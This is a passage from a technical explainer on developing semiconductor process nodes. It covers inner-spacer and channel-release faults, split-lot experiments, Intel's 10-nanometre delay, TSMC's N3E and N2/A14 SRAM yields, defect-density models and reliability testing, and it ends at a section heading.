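Suppose heat early in the flow makes some germanium spread into the silicon. The boundary between the layers blurs, and the notch etch, which relies on the difference between the two materials, cuts too shallow in places, so the inner spacers there are too thin. This does no harm until channel release, when the etchant breaks through a thin spacer and etches the source or drain, which in p-type transistors is usually silicon-germanium too. Gate metal then fills the cavity and can short the gate to the drain. A contact that lands on a source that has been partly etched away has high resistance.

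The release team could have tested its etch thoroughly on wafers with good spacers without seeing this fault. Making every notch deeper would protect the source and drain, but thicker inner spacers leave the gate covering less of each sheet, which weakens the transistor. The best solution might be a cooler step much earlier in the flow.

| Step | Fault | First chance to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer growth and early heating | Germanium spreads into the silicon | X-ray measurement of the films, or a cross-section after the heating |
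| Inner spacers | A spacer is too thin | Optical measurement of a repeating test pattern, or a cross-section |
| Channel release | The etchant hollows out the source or drain | A cross-section |
| Gate fill | Metal shorts the gate to the drain | Electrical test after the first wiring layer |
| Contacts | Resistance is too high | The same electrical test; for rare failures, a large SRAM array |

A cross-section shows only a few transistors, so it will probably miss a fault that affects one in a million. In a hypothetical 80-layer flow that takes 1.2 days per layer, the inner spacers might come at layer 10 and the first electrical test at layer 30. If a mistake in the spacers causes a short, the team learns of it 24 days later. If the short is so rare that only the finished memory array reveals it, the team learns of it after 84 days.

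### Baselines, split lots and fault tracing

Integration engineers begin by freezing a baseline, a written list of every recipe, mask and approved machine. They run it unchanged on a regular series of lots to learn how much the results vary on their own. A module team with a new recipe must show that it beats the baseline before the recipe can join the flow. This slows the team down, but if five teams changed their recipes at once, nobody could tell which change had caused a drop in yield.

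The earlier example of a split lot varied one step. To find interactions, engineers have to vary at least two. In this invented example, they divide 24 wafers into four groups of six and measure the yield of test circuits:

| | Old release etch | New release etch |
|---|---|---|
| Old inner spacer | 80% | 83% |
| New inner spacer | 84% | 70% |

Each new recipe improves yield on its own, so both would have passed separate tests. If the gains added up, the combined yield would be 87%, but it is 70%.

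Interactions are also harder to measure than single changes. If yield varies from wafer to wafer by a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the 17-point figure is about 4 points, so the interaction is almost certainly real. An interaction of 5 points would be hard to tell from chance. Halving the error would take four times as many wafers, or 96, whatever software is used to analyze the results. A flow with 20 modules has 190 possible pairs, and engineers can test only a few, so a model that predicted which pairs were likely to interact would be valuable even if it were often wrong.

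When a lot fails, electrical data help identify the module responsible. Test chips include structures that each isolate one kind of fault, such as a chain of thousands of contacts or two interlocking combs of wire that should never touch. If the contact chains are normal but current leaks from gate to drain, engineers suspect the spacers or the release etch. The position of the failures is another clue. A ring of bad chips at the wafer's edge often comes from etching or polishing, while a failure at the same place in every exposure suggests a defect in the mask. Engineers also check whether the bad wafers went through the same chamber, then cut one open.

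Because an explanation that fits the data can still be wrong, the team re-runs the flow with the suspected step changed on half the wafers and checks whether the fault disappears only on those. If it does, the change enters the baseline. Engineers then measure the transistors again, because a new spacer alters their capacitance and therefore their speed. They update the device models, and if the fault still occurs in certain layouts, they add a design rule that forbids those layouts. Customers receive these changes in a new version of the design kit.

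### Fixing the process or relaxing its targets

If a fault remains after several rounds, managers can keep working on it or relax a target, for example by allowing more space between gates. Continuing uses more wafers and engineers' time, may leave machines idle, and makes customers wait. Relaxing the target may bring the node to production sooner, but customers get larger or slower chips for as long as they use the node.

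A wider spacing costs customers more the later it is introduced. Early in development, it changes only draft rules, but after tape-out it can mean a redesign and new masks. A company that makes its own chips bears both the manufacturer's and the customer's costs, but it can weigh them without negotiating with anyone.

### Intel's 10-nanometre delay

Intel first planned volume production of its 10-nanometre node for late 2016, according to AnandTech. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel Hits Snag On The Way To Next-Generation Chips* noted that the first chip had once been expected as early as 2015.

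| Date of plan | Volume production expected |
|---|---|
| Original schedule | Late 2016 |
| July 2015 | Second half of 2017 |
| Before April 2018 | Second half of 2018 |
| April 2018 | 2019 |

Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, explained the first postponement on the July 2015 earnings call, transcribed in *英特爾 (INTC) 2015 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2015). EUV was not ready, so Intel needed more multi-patterning, which forms one fine pattern in several rounds of exposure or etching, and it was also changing materials. Krzanich said that customers wanted predictable dates and that the new date meant "millions of units" rather than samples.

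By April 2018 Intel was shipping 10-nanometre chips only in low volume. In the *INTC Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Krzanich said that the transistors worked and performed as expected, but that multi-patterning, which took four, five or six rounds for some features, was causing too many defects. He also thought Intel "bit off a little too much" by trying to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into each unit of area as in the previous node, compared with 2.4 times at 14 nanometres and 1.5 to 2.0 times for the rest of the industry.

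Intel's engineers had described the process at a conference in December 2017. Besides aiming for higher density, it used cobalt in the finest wiring and placed gate contacts directly above the working part of the transistor, and each change made the others harder to debug.

Heavy use of multi-patterning made yield hard to forecast because small errors in the estimated yield of each patterning round compound. Suppose a chip has ten critical layers and each round leaves 99% of chips unharmed. Then 90% of chips survive with one round per layer, and 61% survive with five. If the true figure per round could be anywhere from 98.5% to 99.5%, the forecast ranges from 86% to 95% for one round per layer and from 47% to 78% for five. Such a small difference in yield per round can therefore determine whether the node is profitable.

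On the April call, Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS instead suspected a flaw in the design libraries, the ready-made circuit blocks from which designers assemble a chip, and asked why Intel did not skip to 7 nanometres. Krzanich replied that the libraries had to be sound because products were shipping. Shipping rules out a basic malfunction, but not layouts that were too hard to manufacture. He also said that roughly 80% of the equipment and the lessons from 10 nanometres would carry over to the next node. SemiAccurate's *When is Intel's 10nm process scheduled for* (2018), a long-standing critic's account, accepted that chips were technically shipping but treated the shipments as a publicity stunt. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019* blamed multi-patterning, but it was relaying Krzanich's diagnosis, not independently confirming it. None of these accounts separates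 the yield lost to patterning from the yield lost to new materials.

Intel could wait because it had improved its 14-nanometre chips' performance by more than 70% since the first ones, according to Krzanich. It chose to keep fixing the 10-nanometre process and planned to return to a factor of 2.4 at 7 nanometres. In April 2019 his successor, Bob Swan, said that 10-nanometre products were moving through the factory twice as fast and that Intel expected to qualify Ice Lake, its first volume product on the node, that quarter (Tom's Hardware, *Intel Qualifying 10nm Ice Lake CPUs, Expects First Full-Year Revenue Decrease*, 2019). Intel kept revising the process and eventually sold a later version as Intel 7.

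### TSMC's move from N3 to N3E

TSMC instead relaxed its 3-nanometre node with N3E, which it announced well before the original process, often called N3B, reached production. C.C. Wei promised an "improved manufacturing process window", according to 3DTested's *TSMC's First 3nm ICs in Q1 2023, 3nm Extended Node Incoming*.

| | N3B | N3E |
|---|---|---|
| Tightest spacing of gates | 45 nm | 48 nm |
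| EUV layers (outside estimates) | 25 | 19 |
| Logic density compared with 5 nm | 1.7 times | 1.6 times |
| SRAM cell | 0.0199 µm² | 0.021 µm², same as 5 nm |
| Speed gain over 5 nm | 10–15% | 18% |
| Power saving over 5 nm | 25–30% | 32% |

The densities, cell sizes, speeds and power savings come from AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution*, and the gate spacings and layer estimates from WikiChip Fuse. TSMC said three critical layers that had needed double patterning with EUV now needed only one exposure each. WikiChip Fuse interpreted this to mean that six exposures had been removed, counting both wires and the connections between them. N3E also had no self-aligned contact, perhaps because its looser spacing left enough room for an ordinary one.

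Based on the advertised densities, the same logic takes up about 6% more area on N3E. To make up for this, the wafer must cost about 6% less, or yield must rise, for example from 70% to about 74%. TSMC hasn't published the prices or yields needed to tell whether customers paid less per chip. Customers whose chips are largely SRAM gained the least, because their memory did not shrink.

In its *Q3 2022 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2022), TSMC said that N3 would enter volume production that quarter with good yield, that demand exceeded supply, and that N3E was ahead of plan. Outside accounts were less favourable. SemiWiki judged N3 at least six months late and relayed reported yields of 60% to 80%. SemiAnalysis reported rumours that many customers had stayed on 5-nanometre processes or chosen N3E, leaving Apple as almost the only large user of N3B. These accounts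 don't prove that N3B yielded badly, since a process with good yield can still cost too much if it needs six more EUV layers.

The two processes follow different design rules, so a customer that had designed for N3B could not move to N3E without redesigning its chip. Other customers waited about a year longer. TSMC paid to develop both processes, but it could ship N3B while it finished N3E, which it had started early instead of waiting for N3B to fail.

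### Intel's separate trial of backside power

Intel planned to introduce a nanosheet transistor, RibbonFET, and backside power, PowerVia, together in its 20A node. AnandTech's *Blue Sky Creek* reports that Intel considered PowerVia the riskier of the two, and links this caution to the company's overambitious 10-nanometre plan. Intel therefore built a test process that combined PowerVia with the proven transistors of its Intel 4 node. If PowerVia had failed, Intel could have shipped RibbonFET without it.

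The test chip, Blue Sky Creek, used small processor cores that Intel had already designed for Intel 4. Smith (2023) reported in *Intel Details PowerVia Chipmaking Tech* that taking the power lines off the front let Intel widen the spacing of the finest wiring from 30 to 36 nanometres. In June 2023 Intel said that the chip ran about 6% faster and that its defect density was about two quarters behind Intel 4's.

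PowerVia also threatened to make faults harder to find, because engineers normally examine a faulty transistor from the back of the chip, which power wiring now covers. According to Intel, the designers planted errors in the test chip without telling the debugging team, and the team found them. Debugging took slightly longer than usual, according to the conference abstract cited in Tom's Hardware's *Intel to Show Off E-Core-Based CPU with Backside Power Delivery*. Solving this problem on a test process probably saved time later, when engineers had to find unintentional faults.

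The trial resembles the four-way split above with one group missing. Intel published results for old transistors with old power delivery and for old transistors with PowerVia, then combined RibbonFET and PowerVia in 20A. It did not publish a comparable trial of RibbonFET with old power delivery. A fault that appeared only in 20A could therefore have come from RibbonFET alone or from its interaction with PowerVia.

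Intel never put 20A into volume production. Ben Sell, a vice president of technology development at Intel, wrote in *Continued Momentum for Intel 18A* (2024) that 20A had successfully joined the two technologies for the first time, and that the next node, 18A, already had so few defects that Intel could move its engineers there early. *Intel skips 20A production*, from heise online, observed that the company was presenting a cancellation as good news.

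Lip-Bu Tan, who became Intel's chief executive in March 2025, has said that 18A's yield was very poor when he arrived. In July 2026, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a report that Intel had fixed large differences in yield between wafers. In November, Tan put yield at 70%, but *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (快科技, 2026) pointed out that he did not say whether he was counting all chips that function or only those good enough to sell. Intel has not attributed the early losses to either technology, so the trial may have worked as intended and still left the harder problems for 18A.

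### What prediction and faster analysis could have changed

Intel's 10-nanometre node slipped by up to three years, long enough for nine consecutive full-flow cycles of 120.5 days each, as in the earlier example. Removing all 15 days of analysis and decisions from each cycle would have saved 135 days, or about four and a half months. The actual saving may have been smaller, because Krzanich said in April 2018 that Intel understood the causes and had defined the fixes, which would "take time to implement and qualify". If he was right, faster analysis could have done little after that date.

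Better prediction could have saved more, but only if it had come early enough to change the density target. Engineers could count the patterning rounds on paper and measure the defects from each round on short-loop wafers. Together, the count and the measurements might have shown that the likely range of yields was dangerously wide. But engineers would still have needed wafers with both cobalt wiring and the new gate contacts to see how these combined with the patterning errors. Managers would also have had to act on the forecast, even though a smaller shrink meant giving up some of their cost target.

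TSMC could have estimated much of N3B's cost disadvantage without running wafers, since it knew the number of exposures. Better forecasts of cost and demand might have led it to start N3E sooner or to skip N3B. But it had to run the new flow to find out how much the relaxed rules improved yield.

Intel could use simulation to estimate how hot PowerVia's buried transistors would get, but it needed real wafers to learn whether they would survive the polishing that removes almost all the silicon beneath them. Sell found it "most amazing" that they came out so close to ordinary Intel 4 transistors, so Intel evidently could not be certain of that result from its models.

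## Using SRAM test chips and defect density to judge readiness

Managers need to measure whether an integrated flow is improving and when it is good enough for customers. Foundries most often quote the yield of a large SRAM array on a test vehicle. On TSMC's recent nodes, the array has held 256 megabits, or about 268 million memory cells. Engineers also convert yields into a defect density, D0, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre. Outsiders often misread both numbers because the same wafers can give very different values depending on what the company tested and how.

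### How an SRAM cell works

An SRAM cell stores one bit with six transistors. Four of them form two inverters, circuits that turn a high voltage into a low one and vice versa. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, so one side of the cell stays high and the other low as long as the power is on. The bit is a 1 or a 0 depending on which side is high. The other two, the access transistors, connect the two sides to a pair of wires called bit lines, which run along a column. A word line runs along each row and switches on the access transistors in that row.

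To read a cell, the memory charges both bit lines and switches on the word line. The low side of the cell pulls its bit line down slightly, and a sense amplifier at the end of the column detects the difference. To write, a driver forces one bit line low, and the access transistor pulls that side of the cell down until the inverters flip.

The access transistors must be weaker than the transistors that hold a side low, or a read could flip the bit, but stronger than the transistors that hold a side high, or a write will fail. A cell therefore works only if its six transistors are well matched, and designers make most of them about as small as the process allows. N2's high-density cell covers 0.021 square micrometres, according to TSMC's *Memory*, a page of research abstracts. Foundries usually also offer a larger, faster high-current cell.

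### Why the array has to be large

A 256-megabit array contains about 1.6 billion tightly packed transistors, so a stray particle or missing contact almost anywhere will spoil at least one cell. The array is also large enough to reveal transistors that are free of defects but badly matched.

If mismatch between transistors follows a bell curve and a cell fails when the mismatch passes a limit five standard deviations from the average, one cell in 3.5 million fails, and a typical array contains about 77 bad cells. For 90% of arrays to have no bad cells, the limit must be just over six standard deviations from the average. Engineers who measured a thousand separate cells would probably see no failures in either case. Real distributions may depart from the bell curve far from the average, and testing an array this size shows whether they do.

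Transistor mismatch causes more SRAM cell failures at low voltage, so engineers can often distinguish it from a physical defect by retesting at a higher voltage. A cell that recovers probably has weak transistors, while one that fails at every voltage probably has a physical defect. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* reports that N2's nanosheets vary less in threshold voltage than FinFETs, which lets N2's high-current SRAM run at a voltage about 20 millivolts lower. Switching power rises with the square of the voltage, so going from 0.62 to 0.60 volts would reduce it by about 6%.

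### Tracing a failing-bit map to a layer

A tester writes known patterns into the array, reads them back and records the address of every wrong bit. These addresses, plotted by position, form a failing-bit map. Word lines and bit lines normally run on different wiring layers, so the shape of a failure on the map suggests which layer it began in.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Where engineers look first |
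|---|---|---|
| One isolated bit | A small defect in the cell, or badly matched transistors | Transistors and their contacts |
| Two neighbouring bits in a column | An open contact that both cells share | The contact to the bit line |
| The far end of a row | A broken word line | The wiring layer that carries word lines |
| Two adjacent columns | A short between their bit lines | The wiring layer that carries bit lines |
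| One whole column | A faulty sense amplifier, or a bit line shorted to the power supply | The circuits at the end of the column, then the bit-line layer |
| A whole block | A fault in the power supply or address circuits | The circuits around the cells |

The SRAM failure map locates an isolated failure to within one cell, so an engineer knows exactly where to cut the chip. A failed test on a processor may narrow the fault only to a path through many gates and several layers of wiring.

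Isolated bit failures are the hardest to explain, because a fault in any of a dozen early steps can make a single cell fail. Engineers therefore count how often each failure pattern occurs and compare the counts across lots. If paired failures double after a change to the contact etch, the etch is the probable cause, and a few cross-sections should confirm it. Software can sort the failure maps quickly, and AI might help with patterns that nobody has seen before, but someone still has to prepare the cross-sections.

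### The other structures on a test vehicle

Contact chains and wire combs test for particular faults in the wiring. A chain connects many contacts in series, so one missing contact breaks the circuit. If 90% of chains with a million contacts work, about one contact in ten million is bad. At that rate, a product with a billion such contacts would have about 105 bad ones. Test vehicles therefore need many long chains, and engineers have to keep counting failures well after most chains pass.

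Engineers draw combs with different gaps between the wires. If shorts become much rarer when the gap widens by 2 nanometres, the cause is probably rough wire edges or very small particles, and a looser design rule may help. If widening the gap makes little difference, the particles are larger and the team needs a cleaner process.

Ring oscillators measure speed. An odd number of inverters connected in a loop can never settle, so the signal goes round continuously at a frequency of

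1/(2 × number of inverters × delay per inverter)

A ring of 101 inverters with a delay of 5 picoseconds each runs at about 990 megahertz. Copies of the ring across the wafer show where transistors are fast or slow. A wafer with perfect memory yield can still have rings that are too slow for customers' chips.

Larger logic blocks test the irregular layouts of real products. The abstract of TSMC's 2024 paper on N2, on the company's *Logic* page, describes a test chip with more than three billion gates, made up of processor, graphics and other blocks. TSMC used the same combination of a 256-megabit SRAM and a large logic chip to qualify its 5-nanometre node, N5, according to its 2019 abstract.

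### From yield to defect density

The simplest yield model assumes that defects land at random and that a single one kills a chip. A chip of area *A* then has *A* × D0 killer defects on average. Divide the chip into *n* tiny squares, each with a chance *A* × D0/*n* of containing a defect. The chip works only if every square is clean, which has a probability of (1 − *A* × D0/*n*)ⁿ. As the squares get smaller, this approaches the Poisson yield formula:

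*Y* = exp(−*A* × D0)

For a chip of 1 square centimetre, a D0 of 0.4 gives a yield of 67% and a D0 of 0.2 gives 82%. Engineers can calculate D0 from the measured yield *Y* and the chip area *A* using the formula D0 = −ln(*Y*)/*A*.

Real defects tend to cluster, for example in a scratch or near the wafer's edge, which raises yield. If 100 defects land at random on 100 chips, about 37 chips have no defects, but if they all land on ten chips, 90 have none. Two common formulas account for clustering by assuming that defect density varies from place to place.

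Bernard Murphy of Bell Labs modelled the variation with a triangular distribution between zero and twice the average, which leads to

*Y* = [(1 − exp(−*A* × D0))/(*A* × D0)]²

The negative binomial model has an adjustable clustering parameter, *α*:

*Y* = (1 + *A* × D0/*α*)^(−*α*)

A small *α* means heavy clustering, and as *α* grows the formula approaches the Poisson one. Engineers fit *α* to their own wafers.

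| Chip | Poisson | Murphy | Negative binomial, *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm², D0 = 0.2 | 82% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 cm², D0 = 0.4 | 67% | 68% | 69% |
| 8 cm², D0 = 0.2 | 20% | 25% | 31% |

The choice of model hardly affects the predicted yield of the small chip. It changes the predicted yield by half for the large chip, which is close to the biggest that a scanner can print in one exposure. The choice also affects the D0 calculated from a measured yield. A yield of 31% on the large chip gives a D0 of 0.2 with the negative binomial model but 0.15 with the Poisson model. A published D0 is therefore hard to interpret unless the source names the model.

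### What TSMC has disclosed about N2 and A14

AnandTech (2024) reported that TSMC, at its 2024 symposium, put the average yield of N2's 256-megabit SRAM at about 35% in April 2023 and about 70% in March 2024. Some batches exceeded 80% by mid-2024. The company's paper that December gave a figure of "~>90%", and the average was above 90% in April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* (2025).

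*TSMC Technology Roadmap, 2023 Version* (McLellan, 2023), a post on the blog of the design-software company Cadence, is a better starting point. It reported after the April 2023 symposium that the array was yielding over 50%. Both figures could be right if the higher one came from the best wafers, or from arrays after repair, but TSMC has not explained the difference.

Average yield can also be well below peak yield. For N5 in 2019, Cadence reported a peak of more than 90% and an average of about 80%, both without repair. For N2, Lammers reported from the December 2024 conference a peak of 95% without repair. Comparing N2's peak with N5's average would show an improvement of about 15 points, but most of that might come from mixing the two measures.

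Yield percentages also hide how fast a process is improving. The average number of fatal faults per array, −ln(*Y*) in the Poisson model, is a better guide:

| Date | N2 SRAM yield | Fatal faults per array |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | About 35% on average (or over 50%) | 1.05 (or under 0.69) |
| March 2024 | About 70% on average | 0.36 |
| Mid-2024 | Over 80% in some batches | Under 0.22 |
| April 2025 | Over 90% on average | Under 0.11 |

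From the 35% starting point, faults fell about tenfold in two years, halving roughly every seven months. About six of the 120.5-day cycles in the earlier example fit into two years. If N2's progress depended on six such cycles in sequence, removing the 15 days of analysis and decisions from each would have brought the 90% figure forward by about three months. TSMC ran many lots in parallel, so this is only a rough estimate of the possible saving.

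#### The comparison with earlier nodes

TSMC has not published a D0 value for N2, but in April 2025 it showed a chart comparing N2 with earlier nodes at the same stage. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* (2025) reported that N2, then two quarters from mass production, had a lower defect density than the company's 3-, 5- and 7-nanometre nodes had at that point. It also says N2's curve started higher than N5's and closely followed that of the 3-nanometre node. The curves may have crossed, but the article's chart is an AI-redrawn version with no stated values, so readers cannot use it to check.

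The comparison suggests that the change to nanosheets did not set TSMC back. It is weaker evidence that N2 was an unusually clean process. TSMC lined up the nodes by the start of mass production, a date it chooses. If it waits for a lower defect density before starting production, the new node will look better at every point before that date, even if it improves no faster. AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* covered a similar TSMC comparison for N5 in 2020. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reported TSMC's April 2026 claim that N2's yield was improving faster than its 3-nanometre predecessor's, but outside accounts described that predecessor as late and costly.

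#### A14's SRAM yield

The latest yield figure for A14, from July 2026, is close to 90% for its 256-megabit SRAM, up from more than 80% in April (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*). The same article describes the node as progressing faster than N2 had at the same stage. TSMC released version 0.9 of A14's design kit in November (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*), which suggests that the design rules and device models are close to final but does not measure yield.

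N2 reached about 90% roughly a year before volume production. A14 approached that level at least 17 months before its planned production start in 2028, so it looks further ahead of schedule than N2 was at that level, though part of the lead may reflect A14's longer schedule. From baseline setup, which TSMC dates only by year, N2 took two to three years to reach about 90% and A14 took one and a half to two and a half years to approach it, so the ranges overlap.

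A14's array may also be smaller. Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* reports an unconfirmed target of less than 0.017 square micrometres for the memory cell, about 19% below N2's. If the whole array shrinks in proportion, a defect density that yields 88% on N2 would yield 90% on A14. Some of A14's apparent advantage could therefore come from its smaller area, although smaller features are also vulnerable to smaller particles.

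### Why SRAM yield does not give a product's D0

Putting N2's figures straight into the Poisson formula gives a naive estimate of defect density. At 38 megabits per square millimetre, 256 megabits cover about 6.7 square millimetres, or 0.067 square centimetres. A yield of 35% then implies 15.6 defects per square centimetre, and a yield of 90% implies 1.6.

At 15.6 defects per square centimetre, only about one in six million one-square-centimetre chips would work, compared with about 21% at 1.6 defects. But in 张's transcript of the October 2026 call, Wei says that N2 entered volume production with good yield, and few foundries would call 21% good for a chip of that size. N2 had several more months to improve after April 2025, but the calculation itself may also be wrong for several reasons.

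The tested area may be larger than the array. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* calculated two values of D0 for N5 because TSMC's paper did not make clear which chip had yielded 80%. D0 was 4.26 if the figure applied to the SRAM cells alone, which covered 5.376 square millimetres, and 1.27 if it applied to the whole test chip. The second value implies a test chip of about 18 square millimetres. A product of 1 square centimetre would have yielded 5.4% in the first case and 32% in the second. These yields match Murphy's formula, while the Poisson formula gives 1.4% and 28%. The area is also unclear for N2, because Lammers attributes the 95% peak to test chips that also contained a graphics processor and a high-speed data link.

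Even the array's area depends on what one counts. By TSMC's figures, N2's cells alone would reach about 48 megabits per square millimetre, so roughly a fifth of the array must be sense amplifiers, drivers and other supporting circuits. Lapedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* describes 580-kilobit blocks in which TSMC minimised these circuits. A 256-megabit array would need about 450 such blocks, and any wiring between them would add to the area.

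Repair can change the result even more. Memory designers often include spare rows and columns, which the tester can switch in to replace faulty ones. With an average of 1.05 faults per array, 35% of arrays have no faults. If spares can fix any single fault, 72% pass, and if they can fix any two, 91% do. The same wafers could therefore produce either N2's April 2023 figure or its April 2025 figure. The published N2 averages come with no statement about repair.

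The pass criteria also affect the calculated defect density. An array that holds every bit at 0.75 volts may lose some at 0.55 volts or at high temperature. Those failures come mostly from transistor mismatch, but the formula counts them as defects. A product with larger memory cells or a higher supply voltage might not have them at all.

Dense SRAM is more easily damaged than most of the circuitry in a product. A particle that shorts two wires in a memory cell might land harmlessly in the wider spaces of an analog circuit. Defect density (D0) calculated over the SRAM's small area therefore tends to be higher than it would be for a whole product made on the same process.

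Comparing yield figures is even riskier when the chip is not identified. In 2024 PhoneArena's *TSMC's test run of 2nm chips* relayed an unconfirmed report that N2 trial production had yielded 60% or more. If the trial chip covered 1 square centimetre, a 60% yield would imply a D0 of 0.5, about a third of the 1.6 that the higher SRAM yield of about 90% from late that year seems to imply. Intel's 70% for 18A is also hard to compare because the chip is not stated.

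### Turning the results into a gate

If a company agrees the test conditions in advance, SRAM yield can still work well as a gate. The thresholds below are invented.

| Item | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|
| Circuit | 256-megabit high-density array, with its area stated |
| Repair | None |
| Conditions | Every bit correct from 0.55 to 0.90 volts, both cold and hot |
| Sample | Every array on at least four lots from the frozen flow |
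| Average yield | At least 90% |
| Worst lot | At least 85% |
| Trend | No increase in faults over the last three lots |

#### Sample size and spread between lots

With 100 arrays and a true yield of 90%, the measured yield will usually fall between 84% and 96%. For a 0.067-square-centimetre array, those yields correspond to defect densities of 2.6 and 0.6 per square centimetre. With 10,000 arrays, the range narrows to 89.4–90.6%.

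Those calculations assume that the arrays are independent, but wafers in one lot go through the same machines in the same week. If average yield varies between lots with a standard deviation of 5 points, the mean of four lots has an uncertainty of 2.5 points, no matter how many arrays each lot contains. Reducing that uncertainty to one point would take 25 lots.

The average can also hide an unstable process. Lots at 97%, 96%, 95% and 72% have the same average as four lots at 90%. The first process may be better if engineers can find out what went wrong with the 72% lot, but customers would not want to depend on it yet.

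If the team starts the four lots two weeks apart to prove stability, and each spends 96 days in the factory, the last wafers come out 138 days after the first lot starts. Starting all four on the same day would save six weeks but show less about how the machines drift. Faster analysis cannot shorten this wait, but AI could help by predicting from measurements partway through the flow that a lot will fail, so that the team can fix the process and start again weeks earlier. Any significant change to the frozen flow restarts the count, which is a strong reason not to freeze it too soon.

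#### Voltage range

Engineers test each array over a grid of voltages and mark where it passes on a chart called a shmoo plot. They also record the lowest voltage at which each array works. A TSMC paper on 2-nanometre SRAM in the material for the VLSI Symposium (2026) includes both. Its memory has separate supplies for the cells and the surrounding circuits, so the plot shows which combinations of the two voltages work.

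The distribution of the arrays' lowest working voltages matters more than the average, because a chip with many arrays on one supply has to run at the voltage its worst array needs. If 99% of arrays work at 0.55 volts, a chip with 50 of them has only a 61% chance that all of them work at that voltage. The designer can raise the voltage (which uses more power), switch to larger cells, or add circuits that make weak cells easier to read and write.

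#### Trend and threshold

A process that has reached 88% yield and is still halving its faults every seven months may be a better choice than one that has stayed at 91% for a year. The comparison works only if the array, repair rules and test conditions stay the same, because the area then cancels out and the ratio of fault counts is meaningful even when the area is unknown. A new test program can sharply raise measured yield without any change to the wafers, so a careful team retests some old wafers whenever it changes the program.

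No single yield threshold suits every node. TSMC reported N5's 80% average yield only months before volume production, which was due in the first half of 2020. N2 had passed 90% well before it reached the same stage. Draper (2020) noted in *TSMC Unveils Details of 5nm CMOS Production Technology Platform* that N5's defect density was still falling at the time, and this trend was presumably part of TSMC's case for going ahead.

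### Faults that an SRAM array misses

SRAM repeats a few layouts millions of times, and engineers tune the process to print those layouts well. Logic uses many more layouts, including rare combinations of neighbouring cells that may print badly. It also uses wiring layers above the ones the memory needs, so a defective upper layer could ruin a processor while leaving the SRAM yield unchanged. SRAM yield also doesn't measure the timing of logic paths. A path that is 5% too slow fails at the customer's target frequency even if every gate in it works. A large logic test chip can reveal these faults, but TSMC's N2 paper gives a yield percentage only for the SRAM.

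Analog circuits fail in ways that a memory test doesn't measure. A data link or voltage regulator may be sensitive to noise, or may depend on resistors and capacitors that SRAM cells don't contain. These circuits usually degrade gradually, so engineers have to compare their measured performance with a specification instead of counting bad bits.

Large chips are the hardest to judge from a small array. Suppose the SRAM array yields 99% without repair and defects are equally harmful everywhere. D0 is then 0.15 defects per square centimetre, and a chip of 8 square centimetres, about 120 times the array's area, would yield only 30%. Improving the process until the array yields 99.9% would raise the chip's yield to 89%, nearly tripling the output of good chips. Designers can reduce the problem by adding spare processor cores to replace faulty ones. But a large chip can also overheat locally or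 lose voltage along its power wiring, and a small array would not show either problem.

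## Qualifying the process for reliability

SRAM and logic yields measure how many circuits work when they leave the factory, and reliability qualification tests whether those circuits will still work years later. *Introduction to Qualification Plan* (Shauly, 2025), a lecture from the foundry Tower Semiconductor, gives 100,000 hours, or 11.4 years, as a typical target for consumer chips. Some customers accept five or seven years, while other markets require up to 20. Tests can't run that long, so engineers run circuits at higher temperatures and voltages than normal and use the results to calculate the lifetime under normal conditions.

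### How transistors and wires wear out

The voltage across a gate insulator slowly creates defects in it. When enough of them line up to form a path, current breaks through and the transistor fails. To measure how long this takes, engineers hold capacitors at a raised voltage and record when the leakage jumps. *Guidelines for reliability testing on circuit level* describes a constant-voltage method for insulators thinner than 5 nanometres, as well as quicker tests that raise the voltage or current until the insulator fails.

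A chip contains far more insulator than a test capacitor, so its weakest spot fails sooner. If failure times follow a Weibull distribution, a standard model of wear-out with a shape parameter *β*, chips with *N* times the insulator area of the test capacitors reach the same percentage of failures *N*^(1/*β*) times sooner. With *β* = 1.5 and 10,000 times the area, they reach it 464 times sooner.

Bias temperature instability affects transistors that stay switched on while hot. Charge collects in traps in and around the gate insulator, which shifts the threshold voltage and slows the transistor. Designers allow for the slowdown with a margin in the chip's timing, as *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Part of the shift disappears when the stress stops, so a slow measurement makes the damage look smaller than it is.

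Hot-carrier damage occurs when current flows through the transistor and some electrons gain enough energy near the drain to damage the boundary between the channel and the insulator. Foundries offer transistors with several threshold voltages. According to Shauly, those with a high threshold resist bias temperature instability better but suffer more hot-carrier damage. Testing only one version could therefore miss the weakest one.

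In electromigration, the flow of electrons pushes metal atoms along a wire until a gap opens. The usual model, Black's equation, makes the median life proportional to

*J*^(−*n*) × exp(*Ea*/*kT*)

where *J* is the current density, *T* is the absolute temperature, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *Ea* is the activation energy, which sets how strongly heat speeds up the failure. If *n* is 2, doubling the current cuts the life to a quarter.

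| Mechanism | Test structure | Stress | Common failure criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulator breakdown | Capacitor or transistor gate | Constant raised voltage, usually hot | Sudden jump in leakage |
| Bias temperature instability | Single transistor with source and drain grounded | Raised gate voltage, often at 125 °C | Threshold shift of a set size, such as 50 millivolts |
| Hot-carrier damage | Short transistor | Raised gate and drain voltages, with current flowing | Drive current down by 10% |
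| Electromigration | Narrow wire with a connection to another layer | Constant high current in an oven, often near 300 °C | Resistance up by 10% to 20% |

These criteria are conventions that each company chooses for itself. The *Foundry Process Qualification Guidelines* (2014) from JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's main standards body, describe how to test but set no pass or fail values. Two foundries can therefore both report a ten-year life but allow different amounts of damage in that time.

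### Process qualification and product qualification

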